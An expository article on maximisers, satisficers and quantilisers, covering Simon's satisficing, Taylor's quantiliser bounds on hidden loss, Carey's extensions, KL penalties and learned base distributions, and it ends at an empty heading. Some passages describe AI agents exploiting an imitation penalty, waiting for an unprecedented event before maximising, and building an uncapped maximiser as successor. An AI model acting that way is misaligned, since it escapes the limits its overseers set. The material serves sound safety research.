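# Maximisers, Satisficers and Quantilisers: How Each Chooses Alone and in a Shared Outcome

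## Three ways to choose an option

Maximisers, satisficers and quantilisers are three idealised kinds of decision-maker. A maximiser, the standard agent of economic theory, takes the best option it can find. A satisficer takes any option that is good enough. Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a more realistic picture of how people and firms decide. A quantiliser picks at random from the best few of the options that a reference source, such as an ordinary person, might have picked. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a safer design for powerful AI systems.

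An option is anything an agent can choose, such as a single action, a plan, or a policy that covers many actions. A payoff function u gives each option x a score u(x). A choice rule takes a payoff function and returns either the options the agent might choose or the probability that it chooses each one. Two agents with the same payoff function can behave very differently if they use different choice rules.

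### The rules in symbols

The maximiser (in full, argmaximiser) follows the rule

argmax(u) = {x : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every option y}.

If several options tie for the top score, the rule returns all of them. A finite set of options always has at least one with the top score, but an infinite set may have none. For example, if the options are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and each number is its own payoff, every option has a better one.

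Satisficers come in two versions. A threshold satisficer has a fixed aspiration level α and accepts

{x : u(x) ≥ α}.

An anchored satisficer has a fixed option s, its anchor, and accepts

{x : u(x) ≥ u(s)}.

The anchor s might be "do nothing" or a plan that a person has already approved. For any one payoff function u, the anchored satisficer is a threshold satisficer with α = u(s), but its threshold changes when the anchor's payoff changes. It can always accept the anchor itself, whereas a threshold satisficer with a fixed α may have no option that reaches α.

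A quantiliser needs two further ingredients: a base distribution γ, which gives each option a probability before anyone looks at payoffs, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank the options by payoff and go down the list from the top, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. Then sample from that top slice. An option x that lies wholly inside the slice gets probability

γ(x)/q,

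and an option below the slice gets 0. Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Usually one option lies only partly within the slice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives that option the probability left over from those above it. Suppose ten options have base probability 0.1 each and q = 0.35. The best three get 0.1/0.35 = 2/7 each, and the fourth gets the remaining 1/7. If the fourth and fifth options tie, Carey orders them arbitrarily, so one gets the whole 1/7 and the other gets nothing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead splits the remainder among tied options in proportion to γ, so each would get 1/14.

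The maximiser and both satisficers return a set, while the quantiliser returns a probability distribution. A set is a weaker prediction because it rules out some choices but gives no probabilities for the rest. The set-valued quantiliser keeps the list of options in the top fraction and drops their probabilities. Conversely, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* turns the threshold satisficer into a random chooser that picks each acceptable option with equal probability, an extra assumption that the idea of "good enough" doesn't require.

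### Ten plans

Suppose ten plans, numbered 1 to 10, are equally likely under γ, and each plan's payoff equals its number. The maximiser takes plan 10. A threshold satisficer with α = 7 accepts plans 7 to 10. A 0.4-quantiliser chooses among the same four plans, taking each with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

So far the satisficer and the quantiliser look like the same agent. Now add 10 to every payoff, or subtract 10 from every payoff:

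| Rule | Payoffs 1 to 10 | Payoffs 11 to 20 | Payoffs −9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | plan 10 | plan 10 | plan 10 |
| Threshold satisficer, α = 7 | plans 7 to 10 | all ten plans | no plan |
| Anchored satisficer, anchor plan 7 | plans 7 to 10 | plans 7 to 10 | plans 7 to 10 |
| 0.4-quantiliser | plans 7 to 10, 1/4 each | plans 7 to 10, 1/4 each | plans 7 to 10, 1/4 each |

The threshold satisficer has an absolute standard, so every plan passes in good times and none passes in bad times. The quantiliser's standard is relative, so it picks from the top four plans even when all four are terrible. The threshold satisficer is the only agent in the table whose choices depend on the size of the payoffs. The other three use only the order of the payoffs, so any rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change their choices.

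The anchored satisficer's standard depends on the payoff of one plan, though, while the quantiliser's depends on the whole base distribution. Suppose plan 7 turns out to be worthless and its payoff drops to 0. The satisficer anchored on plan 7 now accepts all ten plans, since each is at least as good as the anchor. The quantiliser replaces plan 7 with plan 6 in its top four. Suppose instead that someone adds ten plans with payoff 0, making twenty plans with base probability 0.05 each. Both kinds of satisficer accept the same plans as before. But the top 40 per cent now contains eight plans instead of four, so the quantiliser goes down as far as plan 3. Adding poor options can therefore lower the quantiliser's standard, which is one reason the choice of base distribution matters so much.

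A smaller q makes the quantiliser more selective. At q = 1 the top slice is the whole distribution, so the quantiliser copies γ, picking all ten plans equally often for an average payoff of 5.5. At q = 0.4 the average is 8.5, and at q = 0.1 or below only plan 10 is left. Carey describes the two extremes as imitation and optimisation, with the qualification that as q approaches 0 the quantiliser takes the best option *in the support of γ*, meaning the best among options to which γ gives some probability. If γ gives plan 10 no probability, the quantiliser won't choose it at any q, but a maximiser would.

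### Simon's satisficer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the idea of "economic man", an agent who knows the available options, knows what will follow from each (or at least how likely each outcome is), and can work out which option is best. He saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a model that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms have.

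Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff function take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The line between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. His running example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The obvious objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's most convincing reply is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He therefore can't compare the two offers, and takes the first one of at least $15,000.

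This is why search is as much a part of the original idea as the threshold. In chess, a player saves work by looking for a good move and stopping on finding one. Simon estimated that a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations of sixteen moves, eight by each player. When he searched two such positions only for lines leading to a clearly won game, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

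In Simon's account, the aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. An agent that finds no satisfactory option can instead keep its level and consider a wider range of options, which Simon associated with more persistent organisms. In *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) summarise the procedure in three steps: set a level, search until the first option that meets it, and if none turns up within a fixed period, adjust the level and resume the search. They also point out that the 1955 paper does not name this procedure. Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later in a follow-up article in *Psychological Review*, where he showed that an organism with very little cognitive ability could keep itself alive by a well-adapted rule of this kind.

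The formula {x : u(x) ≥ α} doesn't show how Simon's 1955 version handles uncertainty. Simon's agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Later formal versions, including the one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare the *expected* payoff with the threshold. A gamble that pays 0 or 20 with equal chance has an expected payoff of 10, so it passes a threshold of 7 in the later versions but fails in Simon's because it might pay 0. The formula can describe either version, depending on whether u(x) stands for the average outcome or the worst one.

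Simon's satisficer also does not need to measure options on a single scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no way to weigh one against another. They can set a separate aspiration level for each and accept any job that meets all three. A maximiser or quantiliser of the kind defined above could not choose in this case, because both need one ranking of the options.

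Some have long suspected that a satisficer is just a maximiser who takes the effort of searching into account. Simon himself gave the best argument for this in the appendix to the same paper. If the seller knows the probability of every future offer, his optimal acceptance price each day is the average price he can expect if he waits. Say he must sell by tomorrow, when the offer will be $10,000 or $20,000 with equal chance. Waiting is worth $15,000 on average, so today he should accept anything above that. Working backwards in this way gives the optimal aspiration level for every earlier day, so a seller who follows these levels is maximising.

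Simon answered that the calculation needs almost complete knowledge of future offers, which real sellers don't have. They start high, watch what comes in and adjust. How far this answers the suspicion seems to depend on the setting, and Artinger and colleagues divide the later literature in the same way. Optimisation sets the benchmark when the options, consequences and probabilities are all known. Satisficing typically falls short of that benchmark, although the optimal search rule is often a threshold rule. Satisficing can outperform far more complicated strategies when the possibilities are not all foreseeable or the best option is too hard to compute.

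### Taylor's quantiliser

Taylor first posted the idea on 28 September 2015, according to the *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, a web forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place. "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" followed in 2016 at the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of AAAI, a large annual AI conference.

Simon doubted that real agents could find the best option, whereas Taylor was concerned about machines that might find it too well. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser tasked with winning money on the stock market. Its payoff function counts only the winnings, so it has no reason to avoid a plan that crashes the market. A hidden loss is harm of this kind, which an option causes but the payoff function omits. Taylor suggested letting γ reflect how likely a person would be to take each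 action. Plans that crash the market are then rare in the base distribution, and sampling from its top slice keeps them fairly rare.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, argues for quantilising with the example of a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even for someone who cannot vouch for any particular apple. *Embedded Agency* calls this "optimizing less hard". The comparison assumes a mostly sound heap, and the survey asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. It also warns that a designer who keeps making the system optimise harder will seem to get better performance, with more risk at each step, until the system fails, possibly without warning. LessWrong describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

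MIRI presents quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing, and Simon's search procedure shows how close the two are. A satisficer could search by drawing plans at random from γ, one after another, and stopping at the first whose payoff reaches α. In the ten-plan example with α = 7, it stops after 2.5 draws on average and is equally likely to choose plan 7, 8, 9 or 10, exactly as the 0.4-quantiliser is. In general, such a searcher matches a quantiliser whose q is the share of γ that reaches the threshold. The match holds for only one payoff function at a time, because the satisficer fixes the threshold and lets the share vary, while the quantiliser fixes the share and lets the threshold vary. If all payoffs rise by 10, the searcher stops at its first draw, so it chooses plans with the same probabilities as γ. If they fall by 10, it never stops.

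### Limited agents and cautious agents

The same formulas therefore serve two purposes that are easily confused. Simon was describing an agent limited by its information and computing power. His seller would take $25,000 if he knew the offer was coming, and with more information or computing power he would move towards the maximiser's choice. Taylor was designing an agent that deliberately doesn't always take the highest-scoring plan, even if it can identify it, because a very high score may be a sign that the payoff function leaves something out.

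Suppose plan 10 in the ten-plan example earns its top score by crashing the market. A person acting according to γ would choose it one time in ten, while the maximiser chooses it every time. The 0.4-quantiliser chooses it one time in four, which is 1/q = 2.5 times as often as the person. The guarantees Taylor proved are based on this multiple, but one in four is still unsafe if the crash is bad enough. The threshold satisficer accepts plan 10 along with three others, and its rule doesn't specify how often it would choose plan 10. This omission is serious in a design, though it matters little in a description of a house seller who would be content with any of the four.

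The two purposes also require different tests, and a rule can pass one and fail the other. Researchers can test the satisficer as a description by observing whether people stop at the first acceptable option. They can test a quantiliser as a design by giving it a faulty payoff function and measuring the damage.

### Two agents, one outcome

John Nash published his idea of equilibrium for maximisers in 1950, but it applies to any choice rule. A profile, meaning one option for each agent, is an equilibrium when each agent's option is acceptable under that agent's rule, given what the others chose. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. Two maximisers are in equilibrium only at the two profiles where they pass safely, while two threshold satisficers with an aspiration level of 0 are in equilibrium at all four,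 including the collisions.

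## What is proved about a single quantiliser

Taylor's theorems are about one quantiliser making one choice. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden loss of option x, so the true value of the option is u(x) − c(x). The designer doesn't know c, and assumes only that a person acting according to γ would cause an expected hidden loss of at most some number k. Taylor derived a limit on the expected hidden loss from a quantiliser, and showed that no other strategy gets a higher expected payoff while guaranteeing the same limit.

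### The limit on hidden loss

Write Q(x) for the probability that a q-quantiliser chooses x. Then

Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every option x.

This follows directly from the definition for every option except the one at the edge of the slice, x, which gets the probability left over from the options above it. Together, x and the options above it have base probability of at least q, because otherwise the slice would extend further down. Their base probabilities divided by q therefore add up to at least 1. Each option above x gets its base probability divided by q, so the probability left for x is at most γ(x)/q.

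Now multiply both sides by c(x) and add up over all options:

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x) ≤ k/q.

According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantiliser has at most 10 times the expected hidden loss of γ, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. The proof requires only that c is never negative. The designer doesn't need to know which options are harmful or how many are.

In the ten-plan example, let the market crash that plan 10 causes count as a hidden loss of 10, which makes k = 1.

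| Rule | Average payoff | Chance of plan 10 | Expected hidden loss | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2-quantiliser | 9.5 | 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4-quantiliser | 8.5 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.5-quantiliser | 8 | 1/5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1-quantiliser (imitation) | 5.5 | 1/10 | 1 | 4.5 |

The expected hidden loss is exactly k/q for every quantiliser in the table, so this example is the worst case that the theorem allows. If plan 1 had the hidden loss instead, the 0.4-quantiliser would never choose it and would have a net value of 8.5, while the maximiser would get 10. Quantilising protects against the possibility that high payoffs and hidden losses go together, but it yields less than maximising when they don't.

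### No larger ratio can guarantee as much

A strategy is any probability distribution p over the options. Let t be the largest value of p(x)/γ(x), and let x* be an option where the ratio reaches t. Suppose all the hidden loss falls on x*, with c(x*) = k/γ(x*). The expected loss under γ is then exactly k, which the designer's assumption permits. Under p it is

p(x*) · k/γ(x*) = tk.

A strategy p whose ratio exceeds 1/q at even one option therefore can't guarantee an expected loss of k/q or less. If p gives any probability to an option that γ never takes, p has no guarantee at all, because the assumption about γ doesn't limit the loss there.

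A designer who knows only the average of c can't rule out a hidden loss that falls exactly on the worst possible option, though a real one seldom would. A designer who also knew that plan 10 was the bad one could do better by deleting it. A 0.4-quantiliser choosing among plans 6 to 9 would then have a net value of 7.5.

### A maximiser with a cap

Among all strategies that stay within the limit p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, the quantiliser has the highest expected payoff. If a strategy gives some option less than its limit while giving probability to an option with a lower payoff, moving a little probability from the worse option to the better one raises the expected payoff without breaking the limit. A strategy that cannot be improved this way gives the best option its full γ(x)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from ties, the quantiliser is the only strategy that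 does this.

So a quantiliser solves the problem

maximise Σ p(x)u(x), subject to p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every x.

A quantiliser maximises expected payoff over probability distributions with a cap on each option's probability. All its caution comes from the cap. Within the cap, it optimises the payoff function fully, including its flaws. Maximising expected payoff usually requires comparing the sizes of payoffs, but here their order is enough, because the quantiliser gives the highest-payoff option as much probability as its cap allows, then moves to the next highest.

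### Penalties for unusual options

A designer might prefer something simpler, such as subtracting a penalty for unusualness and taking the option with the best total. For example, the agent could choose the x with the highest

u(x) + λ log γ(x),

where a larger λ punishes rare options more. This agent can settle on one fixed option x* and choose it every time, so its ratio there is 1/γ(x*). In the ten-plan example all the plans are equally common, so the penalty is the same for each. The agent picks plan 10 whatever λ is, and its net value is 0.

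Carey points out that as the number of options approaches a continuum, the possible loss from any rule that picks just one option grows without limit, because each option's base probability approaches zero. All the published methods Carey knew of in 2019 for combining imitation with reward-seeking were weighted sums, and Carey argues that they can incur arbitrarily large losses if the reward is wrong.

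The penalty can instead apply to the whole distribution p, which gives the agent a reason to spread its choices. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/γ(x)) when x is drawn from p. Developers often use this penalty when they train language models on human ratings. A q-quantiliser's divergence from γ is at most log(1/q), but an agent can meet that limit and still choose some plans far more than 1/q times as often as γ does. Suppose γ takes some plan one time in a million. An agent that copies γ 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes that plan has a KL divergence of about 0.08, roughly an eighth of a 0.5-quantiliser's log 2 ≈ 0.69. The agent takes the rare plan about 10,000 times as often as γ does, while the quantiliser would take it at most twice as often.

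Payoffs under γ may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a strategy can have an arbitrarily high expected payoff and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ. The strategy chooses options with payoffs above some huge number t slightly more often than under γ, with a probability proportional to 1/t. As t grows, the extra payoff stays the same and the divergence shrinks to zero. If the extreme payoffs are errors, the strategy's true value may be no better than that of γ.

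### How to choose q

In the survey *Embedded Agency*, the designer picks an acceptable expected error r and sets q = k/r. For example, if k = 1 and r = 2.5, then q = 0.4.

A designer can also choose the q with the best guaranteed value,

G(q) = (average payoff of the top slice) − k/q.

Widening the slice raises G as long as the next option's payoff is higher than the current value of G. In the ten-plan example, G is 6 at q = 0.4. The next plan down has a payoff of 6, so G stays at 6 as q rises to 0.5. The plan after that has a payoff of 5 and would lower G.

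The best q depends heavily on k. At k = 0 every plan that γ includes is safe, so the agent should take plan 10. At k = 2 the best q is 0.6, and from k = 4.5 upwards plain imitation has the best guarantee. Above k = 5.5 even imitation has a negative guarantee, so the agent should do nothing if that is worth 0.

All this assumes that the designer can estimate k, which is hard because k measures what the payoff function leaves out. A bad estimate can make q too large, so that the slice fills up with mediocre options, or too small, so that every option left in the slice may carry a large hidden loss. Sometimes no choice of q helps much, because the payoff function is so poor that high payoffs come only with high losses. Suppose plans 7 to 10 all have a hidden loss of 10. The 0.4-quantiliser then has a net value of −1.5, compared with 1.5 for imitation. Taylor's bound still holds, since the expected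 loss is 10 and k/q = 4/0.4 = 10, but it is of little use.

One variant replaces the top fraction with all options whose payoff is within some percentage of the best. It is less likely to admit mediocre options but more likely to end up with only dangerous ones. In the original example, the options within 10 per cent of the best are plans 9 and 10, for a net value of 4.5. The variant makes more sense if the designer can make a safe option score nearly as well as any other. If a machine's payoff stops rising after one paperclip, and wire and simple tools are within reach, it has many ordinary ways to get close to the maximum, so both versions should find plenty of safe options near the top. That conclusion relies on people correctly judging that an ordinary method would work.

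Making q very small can be useless even when nothing malicious is involved. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that draws from γ but keeps only options whose payoff exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to a quantiliser whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. They treated the payoff as true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average under γ as the threshold rises, because almost all extremely high payoffs come from extremely large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. Their tests on two open reward models, which score the answers of language models, mostly pointed to light tails. They add that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice, so the result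 for light tails may not carry over.

The best results in the table are in the middle, and a recent theorem shows the same pattern for capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that maximises a fixed and imperfect measure of how good outcomes are. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The theorem doesn't directly support any particular q, because it concerns limits on what the agent is able to do, whereas a quantiliser limits how often it takes each option. But it makes it more plausible that the best amount of optimisation lies somewhere between none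 and all.

### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor assumed that everything the payoff function leaves out is a loss. Carey asked what happens without that assumption. Let h(x) be the hidden effect of option x, which may be positive or negative, so that its true value is u(x) + h(x). The average of h under γ is still at least −k. This sounds like a friendlier world, but it weakens the guarantees, because hidden gains on some options can conceal much larger hidden losses on others. Carey proved which rule has the best guarantee in three cases:

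| What the designer knows about h | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| h is never above b | Quantiliser with a suitable q | Average payoff of the slice − k/q − (1 − q)b/q |
| h is never below −m | Maximiser or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest payoff − m, or average payoff under γ − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Average payoff under γ − k |

With b = 0, the top row is Taylor's result. With b = 1 and k still 1, the worst case in the ten-plan example gives plan 10 a hidden loss of 19 and every other plan a hidden gain of 1. These gains and losses still average −1 under γ. The 0.4-quantiliser's guarantee falls from 6 to 4.5, the same as imitation's, and the best q rises to 0.6, with a guarantee of about 5.2. Allowing hidden gains of up to b affects the choice of q in the same way as raising k to k + b.

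Quantilising loses its advantage when hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, because gains on plans the quantiliser never chooses can offset losses on every plan it does choose. With losses of at most 3, the maximiser guarantees 10 − 3 = 7 and the imitator 4.5. The 0.4-quantiliser might lose 3 on all four of its plans, so it guarantees only 5.5. With losses of up to 10, the maximiser guarantees 0, the imitator still guarantees 4.5, and the quantiliser guarantees only −1.5. Carey proves that any strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the maximiser's and the imitator's, so no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two.

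If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, any departure from γ is unsafe. A strategy that differs from γ must take some option more often than γ does and another less often. It does worse than γ if the first option has a huge hidden loss and the second has a gain that offsets that loss under γ. For example, if plan 10 has a hidden effect of −1,000 and plan 1 has one of +1,000, the two cancel out under γ. The 0.4-quantiliser loses 250 on average from plan 10 and gets none of the gain from plan 1, which it never takes. Larger hidden effects can make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

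We have to judge which case a real task belongs to. If the payoff function is a game score and the only worry is a known kind of cheating, hidden effects can only be negative, and quantilising has a guarantee. Carey also ran experiments outside that case. An open-ended task in the world looks more like the case without limits, since ordinary actions can have very large consequences of both kinds. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found this weakness: quantilisers do badly when the ordinary options in γ tend to have very high or very low expected value. A quantiliser may keep the dangers of ordinary behaviour while losing the benefits that offset them.

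### Where the base distribution comes from

Every result so far takes γ as given. If γ describes how people act, a machine will usually have to learn it from examples, and the guarantee then holds relative to the learned distribution. Suppose this distribution gives a probability of 1 per cent to a plan that no person would ever choose, and the plan has the highest payoff. A 0.1-quantiliser chooses it 10 per cent of the time. This is ten times its probability under the learned distribution, but its probability among real people is zero, so the ratio to their behaviour is infinite and the bound does not limit the damage.

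*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that errors of this kind are hard to avoid. It studies agents under a KL penalty and calls quantilisation a closely related approach. The imitator in the paper is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. In a new situation, it shouldn't be confident about what people will do. One hypothesis is that people will go on behaving as before. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened, and then start maximising the payoff function. Both fit all the data so far, so the data can't lower the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first. If the event and the payoff function are simple to describe, the program for the second hypothesis is only slightly longer, and the predictor has to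 give it a meaningful share of the probability.

An agent that stays close to such a predictor can wait for a simple unprecedented event and then maximise. The resulting KL divergence depends only on the length of the extra program. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases with the data but, as Cohen and colleagues proved, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument seems to carry over to a quantiliser that chooses among whole courses of action. If the predictor gives a share s of its probability to maximising, a quantiliser with q ≤ s can maximise outright without exceeding its cap.

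To test whether this matters for actual systems, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but exact versions need too much computation to run.

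A very accurate predictor causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose it predicts with 99 per cent probability that a person will choose plan 6. Even if the remaining 1 per cent of γ all lies on better plans, a 0.4-quantiliser chooses them only 2.5 per cent of the time and chooses plan 6 otherwise. People often fail to choose a plan merely because they didn't think of it, so one possible answer is to have γ also cover plans they might have thought of. Someone would still have to decide which plans those are, and the safety of the design depends on that decision.

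If q isn't too small, an agent with access to γ can quantilise by drawing many options from it, ranking them by payoff and picking one at random from the top fraction q. This is similar to taking the best of n samples. With q at one in a million, the agent would need about a million draws to find a single option in that top fraction. Smaller values require some kind of search, and a contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, considers how to train a quantiliser an open question. The same contributor prefers risk-averse agents whose payoff grows more and more slowly as outcomes improve, partly because such agents still maximise expected utility.

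### Is a quantiliser just an optimiser with a short output?

One critic argues that quantilisers add little to the older idea of letting a powerful optimiser output only a few bits. The critic claims that a q-quantiliser does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That is about 10 bits for q = 1/1,000 and about 20 for q = 1/1,000,000.

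The critic argues that a quantiliser with q near 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as an optimiser limited to n bits of output. If γ generates strategies by running programs made of random bits, the best strategy that fits in n bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantiliser with q slightly smaller than this must do at least as well. Conversely, if a pseudo-random number generator produces a long list of strategies, about one in 2ⁿ of them will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ by payoff, so the first of these should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Naming its position takes about n bits, plus a constant for describing the generator, and an optimiser with that many bits can therefore do as well as the quantiliser. The critic concludes that since restricting an AI's outputs is not a satisfactory way to control it, neither is quantilising.

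This argument seems right about payoffs, and it is a useful warning against tiny values of q. A short output can have large effects if it is an instruction such as "type this program into a computer and run it". But Taylor's theorem is about hidden losses, not payoffs, and the argument assumes a base distribution of random programs. A γ based on people can give a short and dangerous strategy a far lower probability than random bits would. Suppose a strategy takes 20 bits to describe, and people would follow it one time in a trillion. Under random bits its probability is about one in a million, so a quantiliser with q = 1/1,000,000 might choose it every time. With the human γ and the same q, the quantiliser would choose it at most one time in a million.

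So the objection is much weaker if the base distribution accurately describes people. It becomes somewhat stronger again if a machine has to learn that distribution. Cohen and colleagues' ideal predictor favours short programs, and in new situations it gives simple strategies a probability that depends mainly on their length, much as random bits do.

### Does a quantiliser build more quantilisers?

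*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser able to modify itself or build a successor has no special reason to keep its own rule when it does so. The capped-maximiser reading explains why. The cap applies to the agent's choice of option, and "build a maximiser" is one of the options, probably with a high payoff. The payoff function does not reward the agent for capping the new machine as well.

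MIRI replies that handing over to a maximiser may be improbable under γ. If people would do it one time in 10,000, a 0.01-quantiliser does it at most one time in 100. The k/q limit in Taylor's theorem already covers the expected loss from a bad successor, provided that c(x) counts all the later consequences of choosing x.

How reassuring this is depends on whom γ describes. People going about ordinary business rarely build powerful maximisers, but software engineers write optimisation programs all the time, so a γ modelled on them might make the handover quite common and k correspondingly large. The reply also gives the quantiliser no positive reason to build another quantiliser. It makes one bad kind of successor rare but leaves open which rule the more usual successors would follow.

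## Satisficers alone: gaps in the rule, successors and power-seeking

The threshold satisficer's rule doesn't specify how often the agent takes each acceptable option, so no limit like Taylor's applies to its expected hidden loss. In the ten-plan example with α = 7, the satisficer may always take plan 7 or always take plan 10. If plan 10 crashes the market at a hidden loss of 10, the satisficer's expected hidden loss could be anything from 0 to 10.

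### What "good enough" leaves open

If we accept the gap and treat the rule as defining a set of acceptable options, a designer has to plan for the worst option in the set, and for mixtures of policies. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a satisficer that approves any policy with an expected payoff of at least 0.95. If some policy achieves 0.98, the agent may follow it 97 per cent of the time and a worthless policy the other 3 per cent, and still satisfy the rule, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just above 0.95.

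In Simon's version, where the agent stops at the first acceptable option, the order of search determines which acceptable option it picks. A planner that starts with familiar plans that use few resources will usually stop at a modest one. A planner with the same threshold α that makes large improvements to its last idea may jump from plan 6 to plan 10 without considering plan 7. If the planner draws its plans from γ, its caution comes from γ rather than from the threshold.

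Others model a satisficer as a maximiser whose payoff stops rising at α, so it maximises the expected value of the smaller of u and α. When every outcome is certain and some option reaches α, this agent accepts the same options as the threshold satisficer. When no option reaches α, it takes the best one available, whereas the threshold satisficer has no acceptable option.

The two also differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the payoff is the number of paperclips an agent makes and the target is 9:

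| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected payoff capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 |
| 90 per cent chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One chance in 10 billion of 100 billion, otherwise none | 10 | almost 0 |

An agent that compares expected paperclips with the target accepts all four options, including the absurd long shot at the bottom. The capped maximiser accepts only the two certain options, as does Simon's 1955 satisficer, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory.

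The cap therefore gets rid of long shots, but it creates a different problem. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes an AI agent with a payoff of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds nothing to this payoff, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car still has a higher expected payoff than one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always makes success slightly more certain, the agent has a reason to use all the energy it can get. A threshold of 0.95 on the expected payoff would let the agent paint the car and stop, but it wouldn't require the agent to stop there rather than go on to a probability of 0.99999999.

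### Does settling save computation?

Simon proposed satisficing because finding the best option is often too hard, so we might expect that settling for less saves work. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, examined this for games in which two players move a token around a finite network of states. Each move has a whole-number cost. One player tries to make the total cost high and the other tries to make it low. Later costs count for less, so the total is

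w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …,

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the costs of successive moves and d > 1 is the discount factor. The optimisation problem is to find the total when both players play perfectly. The satisficing problem is to find out whether a player can guarantee a total on the right side of some threshold v.

A standard method for optimisation is value iteration, which solves the game for one move, then for two moves, and so on. If no move costs more than μ in either direction, the answer for k moves is within

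μ / ((d − 1)dᵏ⁻¹)

of the true value. An optimiser has to continue until the margin of error is so small that only one possible value is left. A satisficer can stop as soon as v falls outside the margin. This happens quickly if v is far from the optimal cost. If v is very close to it, the satisficer may need as many rounds as the optimiser, which for d ≥ 2 is proportional to the number of states. Settling therefore saves nothing in the worst case, and the player can't tell in advance whether v is close without knowing the optimal cost.

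Bansal and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a method designed for the yes-or-no question, which works only when d is a whole number. An automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, reads the costs one at a time and tracks the gap between the total so far and the threshold v. At each step it multiplies the old gap by d to keep it on the same scale as the new costs. Once the gap is large enough in one direction, no later costs can bring the total back to v, so the answer is settled. Between the two extremes, the gap can take only a limited number of whole-number values. The player's task is then to avoid, or to reach, certain states of a larger network.

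For a given threshold and largest cost, this takes time proportional to the size of the original network. Value iteration takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of possible moves, and longer if the arithmetic involves very long numbers. Bansal and colleagues compared the methods on 291 games with d = 2. Value iteration found the optimum only in games with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton method handled games with more than 50,000. The automaton method slows in proportion to the largest cost, but rescaling the costs can often help.

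It also combines easily with further requirements, such as returning repeatedly to a charging point. Earlier work had shown that optimisation can't handle most requirements of this kind. A robot that only has to stay within its battery life has many ways to do so, and some of them may suit its other tasks better than the one that uses the least power.

In these games, a lower standard saves work because it replaces a hard problem with one that can be solved by a faster method, not merely because it is lower. The comparison is also only with value iteration, not with every way to optimise.

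### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

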